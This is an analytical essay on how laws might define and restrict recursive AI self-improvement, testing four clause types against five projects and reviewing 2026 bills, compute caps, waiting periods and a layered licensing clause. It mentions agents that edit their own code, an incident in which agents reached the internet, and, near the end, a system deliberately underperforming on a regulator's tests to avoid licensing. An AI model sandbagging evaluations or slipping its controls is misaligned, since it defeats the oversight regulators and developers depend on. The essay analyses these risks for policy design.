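The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to particular projects. Of the five below, three are real, one is a composite of everyday work at a large AI company, and one is invented. No court or regulator has ruled on any of them. The facts about the real projects come from the people who ran them, and every verdict is the author's own analysis.

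The purpose-based, output-based and capability-based definitions already have one-sentence model clauses. An expected-result clause in the same form would read: "No developer may carry out research that a reasonable expert would expect, beforehand, to produce a capability gain." So much depends on the details of the wording that each clause needs a broad and a narrow version:

- **Purpose.** The broad version covers a project if a capability gain is among its aims, the narrow one only if a gain is its main aim.
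- **Output.** The broad version covers any measurable gain. The narrow one covers a single activity with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.25.
- **Expected result.** The broad version covers any gain an expert would have expected. The narrow one is Article VIII as Scher and colleagues drafted it, which requires a significant or dramatic gain from a training method.
- **Capability.** The broad version covers a system that can do a useful share of AI research, the narrow one a system that can do a research engineer's whole job.

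### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the scores determine which versions the models build on next.

One of AlphaEvolve's jobs was to speed up part of Gemini's training code. Training involves multiplying huge grids of numbers, which engineers split into blocks that suit the chip, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. Its rule made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the code had probably taken up about a twentieth of the total. The search took days instead of the weeks experts had needed. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it helped train its own successors, though each cycle takes months.

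The purpose-based clause applies in both versions. Google scored results by the running time of training code, so it could hardly deny wanting that time to fall. Even if Google said it only wanted to save money, it chose to do so by making training cheaper.

Under the output-based clause, the verdict depends on whether the regulator counts calculations or chip time, as it did with FlashAttention. The new rule only groups the same calculations better, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1 in calculations and 1/0.99, or about 1.01, in chip time. A 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, includes time savings in its definition of an algorithmic improvement, which seems the better choice. Even by that measure, Google would need 23 improvements of this size to pass 1.25.

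An expert would probably have expected a small saving, because AlphaEvolve had a fast and reliable test to work with.

The broad capability clause also covers AlphaEvolve, so anyone using it would be in breach, including people who have nothing to do with training Gemini. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), safety researchers used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and that FM Logistic used it to plan shorter routes. The narrow clause would cover none of these uses, since people still had to set up each problem, check the results on fresh data and fix what went wrong.

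### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with experiments. They started with one simple coding agent and ran 80 rounds of self-modification:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers that have produced few new versions.
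2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code.
4. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The improvements were in the software around the language model, which stayed the same. They included finer tools for editing files and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

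Both versions of the purpose-based clause apply to this project because the paper presents it as a step toward self-improving AI. Nobody would need to search private messages to establish that purpose.

The output-based clause probably also applies in both versions, because chance can't explain a 30-point rise. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original agent, it scored 19%, while the same model in the improved agent scored 59.5%. That suggests much more computing power would not have made up for the weak software. But they had deliberately made the original agent simple. The finished agent roughly matched the best open-source agent on SWE-bench and was behind the best closed ones. If the law measured gains from the best public method rather than the developer's own, most of the SWE-bench gain would disappear.

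The expected-result versions conflict completely. An expert would have expected some improvement from a system that starts with a weak agent and keeps the best of 80 attempts. But the treaty drafts in If Anyone Builds It and the later paper both leave out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters. So the project most openly devoted to self-improvement seems to fall outside the fullest draft treaty against superintelligence. A regulator could reply that the later paper's list of restricted research "includes" training methods but isn't limited to them, though the regulator would still have to show a material advance toward superintelligence.

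The broad capability clause covers the system because it proposed, wrote and tested changes to an AI agent. However, it could not do a research engineer's whole job or change the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive. Later systems have fewer limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on an ordinary software task, so a customer could start a self-modifying run by asking it to fix a bug.

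### A safety method that also raised general ability

Safety training often makes a model slightly worse at other things. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, reports average losses of 2 to 4 percentage points on general benchmarks. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports the opposite for a stage between a model's initial training and its final polishing. The base model receives a mixture of safety prompts and ordinary ones, responds with structured documents and worked reasoning, and then trains on what it wrote.

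They tried this on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 72% to 81% less often than with the base models, and general ability improved. The safety gains mostly remained after later training that contained no safety data.

The project's stated aim was to develop "safety and general reasoning" jointly, so the broad purpose-based clause covers it. The narrow one probably doesn't, since a court would likely accept safety as the main aim. The broad output-based clause applies because general ability rose. It is unclear whether the gain exceeds 1.25, because benchmark scores would first have to be converted into computing power.

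It is less clear whether the expected-result clause applies. Most experts would have expected safety training to reduce the model's abilities somewhat, and on that evidence neither version of the clause applies. A regulator could point out that the plan included ordinary prompts and worked reasoning, which tend to improve a base model at many tasks. That argument would be stronger now that the result is known than when the project began.

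Neither capability clause applies, because models this small can't do AI research, even if they write their own training text. The answer would change if AI agents did the same safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and tried again. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

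Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on three general benchmarks, but they had no reason to reject methods that raised them. A safety team working under an output-based ban would need a second filter to reject methods that made the model too capable.

### Engineers using a coding agent

Suppose engineers at a frontier laboratory spend three months maintaining their training code with a commercial coding agent. They ask it to fix bugs, write tests, clean up old files and occasionally speed up code. They choose every task and approve every change. The agent can't yet do a research engineer's whole job. This example is a composite, but much of the work at a company like Anthropic must look something like it.

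The requests to make training faster are partly aimed at a capability gain, so the broad purpose-based clause covers them. The narrow purpose-based clause doesn't cover the project, because the project's main aim is to keep the code working. No single task produces a gain close to 1.25, and no expert would expect one to. Three months of such tasks together could, since METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. The broad output-based and expected-result clauses therefore apply to the project as a whole.

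The broad capability clause applies from the day the company gets the agent, whatever the company asks it to do, just as it would apply to a hospital using the same product. A larger request can still turn coding help into research. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work as a researcher on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the unfinished version's scores close to the released model's on the ten behaviours they measured.

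### A self-improvement run that fails

The last project is hypothetical. A company gives 200 copies of its strongest unreleased system two weeks, a tenth of its chips and permission to change its training code. The system has already matched the company's research engineers in tests. The company tells the copies to halve the computing power needed to train the next model, which a small pilot seemed to cut by 10%. The copies test 3,000 ideas. About 75 look like improvements by chance, and none holds up in a second test. The pilot's reduction also proves to have been chance. The company deletes the changes and trains its next model the old way.

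Real research also has partial failures. In a comparison run without self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues kept the same agent in charge of every modification, and progress soon tapered off. The supervision experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* succeeded on small open models, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the result did not hold in production.

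Both purpose-based versions apply to the hypothetical run as soon as it starts, and the instructions prove its purpose. The regulator might not need the instructions under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which presumes that anyone who develops AI above the treaty's computing limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence.

The output-based clause doesn't apply, because the run produced no gain. A ban on attempts, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, could still cover it.

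The broad expected-result clause applies because, after the pilot, an expert would have expected at least a small gain from 3,000 ideas. The narrow clause probably doesn't apply, since few experts would have expected the agents to halve the computing power. The company would cite the failure as proof that success was never likely, so the regulator needs the pilot results as they stood on the first day.

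Both capability clauses apply, even though the system found nothing. The company's lawyers could also argue that this failure shows the system can't do AI research, but that defence is weak because human researchers often find nothing either, and the system had already passed the company's own tests.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "both" means that the broad and narrow versions of a clause each cover the project. Each entry also gives the fact the verdict depends on.

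| Project | Purpose | Output | Expected result | Capability | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training code | Both: the score was training speed | Broad only: 1% less time | Broad only: experts would expect a small saving | Broad only: people set up each problem | Google |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Both: stated aim of self-improvement | Both: 30-point rise over its own start | Broad only: the model's parameters stayed fixed | Broad only: it improved only its own software | The public, plus the companies that supplied the models |
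| Safety mid-training | Broad only: joint aim, mainly safety | Broad only: a gain of unclear size | Neither: safety training usually costs ability | Neither: small models | The researchers, though others could repeat the method |
| Coding agent on training code | Broad only: a few requests for speed | Broad only: small gains add up | Broad only: experts would expect gains over months | Broad only: engineers direct the work | The laboratory and the agent's supplier |
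| Failed self-improvement run | Both: written instructions | Neither: no gain | Broad only: a promising pilot | Both: matched engineers in tests | The laboratory alone |

### Why the verdicts differ

The output-based clause treats the failed run differently than the other clauses do, because only that clause depends on something that happens after the research begins. Under the others, a regulator could stop the run on its first day.

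The broad purpose-based and output-based clauses differ on safety research. *SafeGRPO* (2025), a safety method for models that handle images as well as text, also improved general performance, but the paper presents general ability as something to preserve, not as a goal. The broad purpose-based clause would therefore cover safety mid-training but not SafeGRPO, although both made models safer and more capable. The broad output-based clause would treat them alike.

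The output-based clause also has odd results, because a developer could use the same method on two models, with equal care, and break the law with only one. With *ReSI* (2026), another safety method, scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −0.90 and +2.30 points for three models and fell by more than 0.90 points for a fourth. These were single runs, so chance may explain some of the spread. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) produced an assistant that was better at chat and safety than one trained in the usual way, worse at mathematics and coding, and equal on average. Using it would break the law if the clause applied to the largest gain, but not if it applied to the average change.

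None of the four clauses depends on whether people or AI did the work. If the law covered only automated AI research, it would probably no longer cover safety mid-training, because people designed it. It would still cover AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the failed run. Whether it covered the coding agent would depend on how much weight it gave to the role of the engineers who chose the tasks.

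The evidence column may matter as much as the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues released their code and promised full logs, so their case would be the easiest to prove. The failed run would be the hardest to discover, because it produced nothing visible outside the company. A regulator that relied on public evidence would tend to prosecute the most open researchers first, and others would soon learn to publish less.

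### Counting mistakes by gain and by risk

Counting a clause's mistakes requires a standard for which projects it should cover. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues suggests two. Article I concerns activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, which suggests a standard based on gain. Article II defines dangerous activities as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence, which suggests a standard based on risk.

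The gain test used here is whether a project materially advanced frontier capability. Only the coding agent meets it, and only tentatively, because the evidence is METR's uncertain estimate of the total effect of such assistance at one company. Safety mid-training used small models, the Darwin Gödel Machine remained behind the best closed agents, and the failed run produced nothing.

AlphaEvolve is the hardest to classify. A 1% saving is worth between one and eight days of ordinary progress, depending on which estimate of software progress is right. That doesn't seem material for one project, but Google DeepMind now calls AlphaEvolve a core part of its infrastructure, so it may have produced many such savings.

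Under the risk yardstick, the law should cover a project if, when it began, there was a serious chance of a large or poorly controlled advance at the frontier. The failed run now counts, because 200 capable agents had access to frontier training code and the pilot had given its owners reason to expect success. The coding agent counts too, though less clearly. People approved each change, but engineers who merge several times as much code as before have less time to check it. AlphaEvolve doesn't count, because it was changing only how one calculation was divided up. Nor does the project by Zhang and colleagues, who ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and an unchanging model.

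In the table below, a wrongful catch is a project the clause covers but shouldn't, and a miss is one it should cover but doesn't.

| Clause | Wrongful catches, by gain | Misses, by gain | Wrongful catches, by risk | Misses, by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, broad | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Purpose, narrow | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output, broad | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Output, narrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected result, broad | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
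| Expected result, narrow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Capability, broad | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability, narrow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The five projects show a pattern in how the clauses would go wrong, but they were hand-picked and too few to show how often. Every narrow clause misses the coding agent, the only project that probably mattered when judged by gain. Drafters narrow a clause by requiring something dramatic, such as a declared aim, a large jump or a system that can replace an engineer, but the coding agent contributed through many small jobs that people supervised. Every broad clause covers the coding agent, along with at least three projects that did little or nothing for frontier capability.

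Five of the eight clauses have one fewer mistake when the projects are judged by risk instead of gain. Both purpose-based clauses, both capability clauses and the broad expected-result clause catch the failed run, which is correct by risk but not by gain. The other three, both output-based clauses and the narrow expected-result clause, don't catch it, so they each have one more mistake by risk than by gain.

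The totals depend on how the close calls are decided. If a 1% saving counts as a material advance, the narrow output-based, expected-result and capability clauses each miss one more project when judged by gain. If supervised coding isn't risky enough to count, the narrow capability clause makes no mistakes when judged by risk. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from autonomous research systems would prefer that clause, while someone more worried about a general speed-up would find it misses most of the problem.

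A verdict based on risk can also change while the research stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used a model from 2024 and did not let the system rewrite its own training script, which they left to future work. Anyone can now run their published code with a much stronger model, and a laboratory with enough chips could let the system rewrite the training script too. A regulator that judged by risk would have to reconsider the same code whenever a better model came out.

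## Combining definitions, limiting inputs and deciding borderline cases

All eight clauses misclassified at least one of the five projects, whether judged by gain or by risk. Drafters can avoid relying on a single definition by combining several in one bill, limiting the resources research can use, or letting an agency decide what is prohibited and revise that decision later. Bills announced in Washington and Sacramento in late 2026 include some of each approach.

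### The Human Control Over AI Act

In September 2026 Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of a bill he planned to introduce, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), who had not seen the bill, reports in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that it would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that, without human direction, alter their central goals or the systems for containing them and shutting them down. The ban would stay in force until the federal government has safeguards in place and a new agency approves the activity. Because these accounts rest on a summary, any classification of the bill's wording is provisional.

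The bill's phrase "models that recursively self-improve" could be a capability-based definition or an output-based one. It could cover any model able to improve itself, even if nobody had asked it to, just as an unplugged ice maker is still a "machine that makes ice". It could also cover only models that are actually improving themselves. The regulator would then have to show that an improvement occurred, and a failed self-improvement run would be legal. Under the bill, the agency would approve "the activity", which favours the second reading. Neither reading would require the regulator to prove intent.

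The word "self" causes more trouble. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. A model that helps to train its successor doesn't change itself, because the successor is a separate model with its own weights. If "self" means the same model, the bill would ban almost nothing that laboratories do today. If it means the developer's whole line of models, the bill would cover Gemini speeding up Gemini's training code, but perhaps not one company's model improving another company's. A drafter could avoid the problem by replacing "self-improvement" with "AI systems used to develop more capable AI systems".

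The ban on models that change their own objectives or controls is much easier to enforce, because logs can record a model editing its own shutdown code and nobody needs to measure a capability gain. But the ban addresses a different danger, and it would not stop a model that left its controls alone from finding a method that halves the cost of training its successor.

The bill would also require licences for training and deploying models, and would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory to report to the agency. The criminal penalties are narrower and would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who "knowingly" deploy an unauthorised system. Stan lists no separate crime of running a self-improving model inside a company, so whether an employee could go to prison for that may depend on whether "deploy" includes internal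 use.

The bill would also introduce a strict liability standard, according to a Chinese account of the CNBC report. If the standard applied to the ban itself, a company would be liable for a model that improved itself overnight even if nobody there had foreseen it. The standard may instead cover compensation for damage, which would fit the bill's requirement that companies buy extensive liability insurance before they release a model.

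Khanna consulted several nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers wrote the draft treaty with the expected-result definition. The reported provisions contain no such definition and leave the agency to decide what to approve. Until the agency exists, nobody could approve anything, and no official could tell a company whether the broadest reading of the ban was right, so that reading would do the most damage in the first months.

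### McNerney's moratorium

California State Sen. Jerry McNerney's proposal is simpler, at least as reporters describe it. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) summarises it as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, but neither article includes a definition.

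Both descriptions refer to a kind of technology and not to anyone's aims, which suggests a capability-based ban. But a pause on "development" is narrower than the model clause, which forbids making, holding or running a system. A laboratory that already had a system able to do AI research could keep and use it, as long as it built no new one. The laboratory would get a more capable successor by using the existing system, so the bill would have to count that use as development too.

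The word "temporary" also needs a definition. If the pause ends on a fixed date, developers can store up methods to use the day after. If it ends when the technology is safe, somebody has to decide when that is. Senator Jerry McNerney's companion measure would require continuous oversight of AI development by outside evaluators, who could supply some of the evidence. These are probably the evaluators provided for in SB 813, an earlier McNerney bill that his *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

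### Capping the share of computing power

State Sen. Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The bill relies mainly on input limits, which restrict measurable resources such as computing power or waiting time. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter.

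Accounts of the bill differ on how automatic these limits are. According to the other Focal News report, the office could act only after findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which draws on Becker's press release, describes a cap but adds that the office would need regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options before acting. If the findings come first, the bill depends on an output-based test, because someone has to show that progress is accelerating. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely that a company's lawyers could cite one showing hardly any acceleration.

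A cap that applied automatically would avoid that argument, but it would still need a definition of what counts towards it. Imagine a laboratory that uses 100,000 chips in a month, as follows:

- 45,000 serve customers.
- 10,000 run safety research.
- 3,000 run the AI agents that write code and plan experiments.
- 12,000 run experiments that those agents launched.
- 10,000 run experiments that people launched, using code the agents wrote.
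- 20,000 train the next large model, with methods the agents helped to find.

Suppose the cap is 10%. The laboratory is far below it or far above it, depending on which chips the regulator counts.

| What counts as self-improvement | Share of chips | Under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| The agents alone | 3% | Legal |
| The agents and the experiments they launch | 15% | In breach |
| Also the experiments people launch with the agents' code | 25% | In breach |
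| Also the training run for the next model | 45% | In breach |

Counting the agents and their experiments looks like the best of these options, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can record who started each job. An obvious way to evade this rule is to have an engineer start experiments that agents have prepared. Counting every experiment that uses AI-written code would prevent this, but it would cover nearly all of a leading laboratory's research.

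A legislature could instead cap all research and development computing, whether people or AI agents launch it, so inspectors would no longer have to separate the agents' work from people's. Data Governance Signal reports that developers would have to publish how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Those categories would be detailed enough for this cap, but not for one on self-improvement alone. However, capping all research and development would restrict human researchers as much as AI ones, which goes beyond the bill's purpose.

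Even with three categories, the line between safety research and capability research remains disputed. The bill would let the emergency office require a minimum share of computing for risk mitigation. A laboratory that has to meet that minimum and keep another figure below a maximum has two reasons to classify a doubtful project as safety work. Independent evaluators would verify the monthly reports, but they would have to judge the purpose or likely effect of each doubtful project, just as they would under a ban on research.

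A developer can also raise its allowance by increasing its total number of chips. If the laboratory in the example adds 50,000 chips to serve customers, its 10% allowance rises from 10,000 chips to 15,000, and it can legally do 50% more self-improvement research. A fixed cap on the number of chips used for this research would prevent that, but it would need regular adjustment as chips improve, and it would be the same for large and small companies.

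Nobody knows how much a given cap would slow progress. Researchers who lose half their chips will drop their least promising experiments first, so they will probably lose less than half their results. If, for illustration, progress rose with the square root of the computing spent on experiments, the emergency office would have to cut that computing to a quarter of its current level to halve the pace. The office could learn the real relationship only by setting a cap and observing the effect, and better methods would meanwhile let each permitted chip do more. Quarterly reviews are a sensible response, though software could still improve a good deal between reviews.

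The bill also has to specify which laboratories it covers. Becker said it would apply to the five moving fastest, but he did not name them. Speed is a measure of output, so someone would have to measure output to decide who is covered by a rule meant to avoid measuring it. A laboratory that slowed down would also drop off the list and could then speed up again. A fixed threshold, such as total computing power, would be easier to apply.

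The bill has better prospects than most. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), which identifies the bill as SB 27, reports that both the outgoing and incoming governors support new AI rules. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White expects the legislature to begin work in earnest on 4 January 2027. The text could change considerably before a vote.

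### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic already has a voluntary version of the other limit in Becker's bill. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The bill would make a wait compulsory and let the state set its length.

A wait slows research less than one might expect, because the laboratory carries on with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one. A wait of w days then sets the laboratory back by

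w × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model speeds research up by 10%, a 14-day wait delays research by about 1.3 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait delays research by seven days. The delay cannot exceed 14 days per model, however good the model is. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it published its card for GPT-6 Astra, so even a seven-day delay with each release would slow a company on that schedule by less than a tenth.

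The better reason for a wait is to give people time to test a model before it gets access to the code that trains its successor. Two weeks is not long for this. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI took nearly that long to notice that its agents had reached the internet.

Waiting periods have the same definition problem as caps. Anthropic's wait applies to "capabilities research", so staff could presumably use the new model for safety research from the first day, and someone would have to decide which kind of research a project is. Relying on that judgment may work inside a company that wants the rule to succeed. Becker's wait would apply to using a new model to train others. An inspector could check this from logs showing which model did each job. But the rule may not cover a model that only proposes experiments, or one that writes better software for other models to use.

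Both versions also need to specify when the waiting period starts. A developer keeps adjusting a model for weeks after its main training ends and saves many versions. If the period starts when the developer declares the model finished, the developer can declare it early and keep improving it during the wait. If only a "new model" starts a waiting period, the developer can call a large improvement an update to the old one. Giving every saved version its own waiting period would close both loopholes. The laboratory would then always do its research with a version at least two weeks old, which is a clear and modest restriction.

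### Letting an agency redraw the line

Legislatures and treaty conferences are slow, so a drafter may prefer to let a specialised body update the definition. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives this job to its Research Controls division, which could redraw the line between banned and merely monitored research as the technology changes. If a technique that had looked harmless turned out to halve training costs, the division could ban it without every member state having to ratify a new treaty.

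If the division publicly added a method to the list of those governments must ban, it would tell every laboratory outside the treaty that the method works. Keeping the list secret would protect that information, but researchers wouldn't know which methods were banned. The division might do best to publish broad categories and tell individual laboratories, in confidence, how the categories apply to their work.

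The United States could not simply make the division's latest list part of its criminal law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States joined. Congress would probably need a domestic agency to adopt each change, and the agency would also face limits.

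Congress can let an agency decide what is criminal if it gives the agency clear criteria. In Touby v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the attorney general could temporarily ban a newly invented drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Chemists had been slightly altering banned drugs to get around the law, as developers might alter a banned training method. The drug law can identify a drug exactly by its chemical formula, an advantage that an AI law would lack.

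Vagueness doctrine is a stricter limit on criminal statutes. Under the American Constitution, a criminal law is void if it doesn't tell ordinary people what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they please. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

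Because of that distinction, an expected-result definition is more likely to survive if it depends on whether the particular project had a substantial risk of a large capability gain. A crime of doing "the kind of research that advances AI toward superintelligence" would probably be vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because a judge would have to imagine typical research. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, when a business can ask an agency beforehand what a rule means, or when the prosecutor has to prove that the accused knew the conduct was forbidden. The Supreme Court gave all three reasons in a 1982 case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia.

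For forty years, federal agencies could settle vague terms in a statute because courts accepted any reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court ended this in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), and courts must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. The case concerned a rule that made herring fishermen pay for the government observers on their boats, though the statute was unclear about who should pay. The same dispute could easily arise over auditors inside AI laboratories if Khanna's bill doesn't specify who pays them.

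If Congress banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining the term, and the new agency decided that it covered using AI agents to tune training code, a company could ask a court to reject that reading. The judge might find the agency's reasoning helpful but would not have to accept it. Other judges could disagree until a higher court settled the question, and by then the laboratories' methods might have changed completely.

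Under Loper Bright, Congress can still avoid this problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term. Courts then check only that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. The court's examples included a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations". An AI law could similarly refer to "a system able to do AI research, as defined by regulations", which could prevent years of litigation. The question would take a different form under Becker's bill, because California courts follow their own rules on how much weight to give a state agency's reading of a state law.

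### Whether fuzzy definitions are a problem

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, asked Hernandez whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem. Hernandez wants bright lines, meaning limits clear enough for anyone to tell whether a developer has crossed them, like the fixed quantities of plutonium and uranium in nuclear agreements.

American competition law gives Benson-Tilsen's doubt a good deal of support. Since 1890 the Sherman Act has made it a crime to form a contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", though nearly every contract restrains trade a little. In 1913 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this wording was too vague for a criminal law, and people have gone to prison under it ever since. Courts worked out which practices the phrase covered without any change to its wording.

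The same history also supports Hernandez. Courts eventually decided that some agreements, such as fixing prices with a competitor, are always illegal. Prosecutors mostly bring criminal charges in those clear cases and handle doubtful agreements through civil suits. The law works partly because the conduct that leads to prison is clearly defined. Courts took decades to develop those definitions, and an economy can survive a few wrongly permitted mergers in the meantime. If the first important case under a ban on self-improvement went wrong, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

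A vague rule also restrains cautious companies more than reckless ones, because a cautious company stays well away from the uncertain area while a reckless one goes ahead and relies on good lawyers to defend it. A bright-line rule treats them alike, but both can see exactly how far they can go, and a capable developer can organise its research to stop just short of the limit.

How vague a legal standard can be seems to depend on when someone applies it. If a court applies a vague standard years after an experiment, the researcher had to guess what was allowed, and the ruling comes too late to prevent any harm. Reviewers who apply the same standard before the experiment starts can tell the researcher whether it is allowed. They will still make mistakes, but researchers won't go to prison for misreading the standard. A statute could therefore use vague standards to decide what to permit and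 precise rules to define crimes.

### A layered clause

The following clause puts that idea into practice, with a different definition at each stage:

1. A developer that trains general-purpose models with more than 10²⁴ operations must hold a licence if it has a system able to do AI research, as defined by regulations.
2. A licensed developer must get approval before it uses such a system in any research programme that a reasonable expert, with access to all the developer's records, would give at least a one-in-ten chance of producing a compute-equivalent gain above 1.25. All of a developer's research on training methods in a quarter counts as one programme.
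3. A person commits a crime by carrying out such a programme for purposes that include a capability gain, knowing that it needs approval and has none.

The regulator can enforce the first two rules with orders, fines and suspended licences, without proving anyone's state of mind.

Tests of research ability are too unreliable to justify a prison sentence, but they are good enough to decide who must apply for a licence. An expected-result test suits reviewers who must decide before the work begins. Purpose is hard to prove, so the clause requires proof of it only in the few cases where someone faces prison. The figures of 10²⁴, one in ten and 1.25 are illustrative, and regulators would have to adjust them.

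Applied to the five projects, the clause gives these results:

| Project | Licence needed | Approval needed | Crime to go ahead without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training code | Yes | Not for a 1% saving alone, but it counts towards Google's quarter | Only if the whole quarter's work needed approval and staff knew it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No: the team trained no large model | No | No |
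| Safety mid-training | No: the models were small | No | No |
| Coding agent on training code | Yes | Yes, as part of the quarter's work | For those who wanted faster training and knew approval was missing |
| Failed self-improvement run | Yes | Yes, from the first day | Yes: the instructions prove the purpose, and failure is no defence |

The hospital that uses a capable model to summarise records needs no licence, because it doesn't train large models. Judged by risk, the clause misclassifies few projects. This is only weak evidence for the clause, since anyone who writes one with five projects in mind should be able to make it fit them.

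The result for the coding agent is more troubling because, on four of the five estimates of how fast AI software improves, an ordinary quarter's progress exceeds the threshold gain of 1.25. Every leading laboratory would then need approval every three months to continue at its usual pace. In practice, the second rule would have the regulator set a limit on the pace of progress each quarter, similar to Becker's cap. Raising the threshold to 2 would exempt the slower laboratories, but it would also allow three improvements of 1.25 in the same quarter without approval, since they multiply to about 1.95.

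### Harder cases for the layered clause

Developers might split up their research to stay below the one-in-ten threshold. A programme with a 30% chance of a large gain could be divided into four independent projects with a chance of about 8.5% each. The rule that a quarter's work counts as one programme prevents this within a company. But four companies could still take a project each and share the results, so the regulator would have to treat joint research as a single programme.

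The purpose-based clause did not cover the engineer who asked agents to reduce customer complaints and found the next morning that they had changed the training method. The engineer still commits no crime under the layered definition, but the company may have broken the second rule, because an expert who knew that the agents could edit the training code might well have expected them to try. The regulator could then restrict what the company's agents can access, which is more useful than prosecuting the engineer.

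The first three rules can miss an accidental gain, such as the one from repairing a fault in the training data, because experts may have seen no reason to require approval. The clause therefore needs a fourth rule requiring a developer that finds a large gain outside an approved programme to stop using the method and report it.

Small research groups don't need a licence, even though many useful methods take very little computing to discover, so a university team could discover and publish an important method without asking anyone. A licensed developer would still need approval to use the method in its own research, because an expert reading the published results would expect a gain. The clause can therefore apply to the method where it would do the most harm, unless the developer trains in secret.

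The first rule is the weakest, because everything else depends on it. A developer whose system deliberately underperforms on the regulator's tests, or whose testers don't try very hard, would never need a licence or approval. A statute could require a licence from every developer that trains above a higher limit, such as 10²⁵ operations, whatever its systems appear able to do. The capability test would then matter only for developers between the two limits. The clause would be much harder to evade, but it would rely mainly on computing power to decide who is covered.

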